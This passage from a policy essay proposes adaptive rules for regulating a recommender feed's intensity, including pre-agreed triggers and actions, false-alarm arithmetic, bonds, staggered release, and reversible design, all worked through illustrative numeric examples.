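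Haasnoot and colleagues examined 238 papers on such pathways and found that the method is moving from theory into practice. They also found that it is harder to use when many organisations with different values have to act, and that long-term planning and funding remain a problem. Both difficulties apply to governing AI. AI regulators also have no measure like sea level, which is physical, rises slowly and can't be influenced by a company redesigning a survey.

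### A pathway for a feed

A regulator could start the feed at an intensity of 2, with the old ranking system ready to restore. It would also require the company to give a randomly chosen comparison group a feed based on what its members say they want to see. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Signal | Trigger | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing on the main feed, relative to the comparison group | 0.05 standard deviations lower | Cut intensity by half a unit |
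| Share of sessions that users regret the next day | A fifth above the original level | Freeze intensity and enlarge the survey |
| Share of distressing videos in the most affected 1% of accounts | Above 10% | Limit those videos for these accounts within a day |
| Time that users' sleep takes to recover after a week of heavy viewing | A quarter above the original level | Run a wellbeing experiment before the next update |
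| Practice rollback for a random group of users | Habits not back to normal within a month | Lower the cap to 1 until a rollback works |

The first trigger depends on how long the regulator needs to respond. Suppose a wellbeing gap of 0.1 standard deviations would be unacceptable and the gap could grow by 0.01 a month. If the measurements are two months old and a correction takes three months, the regulator has to act when the measured gap reaches 0.05. The practice rollback tests whether the harm is reversible, and so how large L might be.

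The third signal tracks the most affected accounts because an average could hide them. None of the signals is guaranteed to move before a threshold is reached, so the feed starts at only 2.

False alarms are a serious problem for such a plan. If the company surveys 1,000 people in each group, a harmless feed would reach the wellbeing trigger by chance at about 13% of reviews. With quarterly reviews, 43% of years would have at least one false alarm. With 10,000 people in each group, false alarms would occur at fewer than one review in 1,000. Paying for the larger survey protects the rule as well as the users. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen.

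The rule for loosening should be harder to satisfy than the rule for tightening. One confirmed trigger would be enough to lower intensity. Raising it by half a unit would require all of the following:

- No trigger has gone off for longer than the harm normally takes to appear.
- An independent experiment has found no loss of wellbeing, including among vulnerable users.
- The latest practice rollback worked.
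- The company has not changed the system substantially since those tests.

Somebody also has to act when a trigger is met. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares four American, Chinese and European AI frameworks and finds that their provisions for change don't specify what information would trigger one. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* identifies a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, which lists developments that could prompt a revision but says only that the Commission "may" propose one. Xavier wants stricter controls to start automatically.

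Kolt and colleagues defend some of this vagueness, because detailed rules can't anticipate every surprise. A reasonable compromise is to make the first response automatic and leave the next one to judgement. An automatic freeze gives the regulator time to decide what to do next, and is easy to lift if it was a mistake.

A company could still ignore its own triggers. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans. They could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Suppose ignoring a trigger earns a company €1 million a month, and an audit after three months has a 50% chance of exposing it. The company would gain €3 million before the audit, so the bond would have to exceed €6 million to make cheating unprofitable. The bond works only if the regulator, not the company, measures the signal.

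### Five ways to limit the cost of being wrong

Paying to measure the target can reduce regret more than choosing the best decision rule. At an intensity of 1, the target is worth 7 in the smooth world and 4 in the threshold world, so a regulator could usually tell them apart with a survey that has an error of 1 point. The regulator could then raise the cap to 4 in the smooth world and keep it at 1 in the threshold world. With L at 40, this lowers the worst expected regret from 2.4 to 0.4, ignoring survey mistakes and the time the survey takes.

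Measuring the target finds gradual harm whether or not there is a hidden threshold, but shrinking gains don't prove that there is no threshold further on. Suppose the target follows 8x − x² until it reaches a hidden threshold, then drops to −40. The survey would again find 7 at an intensity of 1, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that 4 was safe. On average, a cap of 4 is worth −6.4, whereas the best cap, about 1.2, is worth 2.4.

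**A provisional cap that evidence can loosen** keeps a temporary precaution from becoming permanent by default. In the smooth world, good measurements would justify raising the cap towards 4. In the threshold world, people may mistake a quiet period for good evidence that a higher cap is safe. Suppose the feed has run at 2.45 without trouble, and that any crossing would have been visible at once. Even if a threshold exists, the feed had about a three in four chance of reaching 2.45 without crossing it. The quiet period therefore lowers the probability of a threshold only from 50% to 43%. On expected value, a cap of 3.5 would be justified only if that probability fell to about 21%.

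Such a cap can also discourage the research needed to revise it. A regulator who is content with the cap has no reason to pay for a study if it stays in force until someone produces evidence, while the company has a reason to delay a study if the cap expires on a fixed date. A levy on large platforms could pay for independent studies on a fixed schedule, so that neither side gains by keeping the question open.

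**Small steps with long pauses** suit the smooth world, where the regulator can find the peak without overshooting far. Spending two years each at intensities of 1, 2 and 3 before moving to 4 gives up 28 points in total, less than the peak yields in two years. But two years may be too short. If harm takes two years on average to appear, with the same chance each month until it does, only 63% of it appears during a two-year pause. Waiting for 95% takes six years at each step, which triples the loss.

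If harm begins at a threshold, small steps are safer than one large step only if a smaller overshoot does less damage or the pauses between steps give regulators time to act on late evidence and stop further increases. Long pauses are also hard to maintain when a company updates its model five times a year, since it would release 30 versions in six years.

**Staggered release** limits how many people an experiment can hurt. If 5% of users get an intensity of 4 while the rest stay at zero, the expected loss in the threshold world with L at 40 falls from 6.4 points to 0.32, averaged over everyone. In the smooth world, the same trial gives a clean comparison between the two groups. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products on a small scale under supervision, work similarly. Kaivanto argues that they keep the possible harm small enough for an amber light. But they usually last only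 six months. If harm takes two years on average to appear, it would show up in time in only 22% of the sandboxes where it would eventually appear.

Staggered release fails when the threshold applies to society as a whole. Suppose a local newspaper closes once 40% of a town's readers get their news from the feed instead. Trials on 1%, 5% and 20% of readers would all look harmless, and full release would close the paper. Releasing the feed town by town would reveal that threshold after one newspaper closed, but it would not reveal a threshold for a whole country. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating rules as provisional and judging them by their effects on the whole system, not by whether each company followed the procedure. That would help a regulator notice the closures, though perhaps only after they had begun.

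General-purpose models are even harder to release in stages. Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes can work for them, because nobody can list all their uses in advance and the models spread easily across borders. Kolt and colleagues add that a small defect in one widely used model can reach every product built on it. For harms like these, a trial on a small group is weak evidence of what full release would do, so the regulator has to rely more on a cap.

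Reversible design reduces the size of the disaster rather than the uncertainty about the shape. With L at 40 and even odds, the best cap yields an average of 5.7 points. Knowing the shape would raise that to 8. Reducing L to 8 would raise it to 11.2 even with the shape still unknown, because a cap of 4 would then be the best choice whichever curve is real. In this example, making the harm easier to undo is worth more than learning the shape.

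For a feed, that could mean keeping the old ranking system in working order, letting users take their subscriptions to another service, and not letting schools or emergency services depend on it. These measures sacrifice little in the smooth world and are valuable in the threshold world. But restoring the software doesn't give a teenager back a lost year or reopen a newspaper that has closed. A company may also not want to reduce people's dependence on its product, because it profits from some of that dependence. The greatest danger is false confidence: if a regulator permits an intensity of 4 because it believes L is 8, and L is really 400, the expected loss in the threshold world is about 150 points. The practice rollbacks should therefore come before the looser cap, and they should test whether people recover as well as whether the old software still runs.
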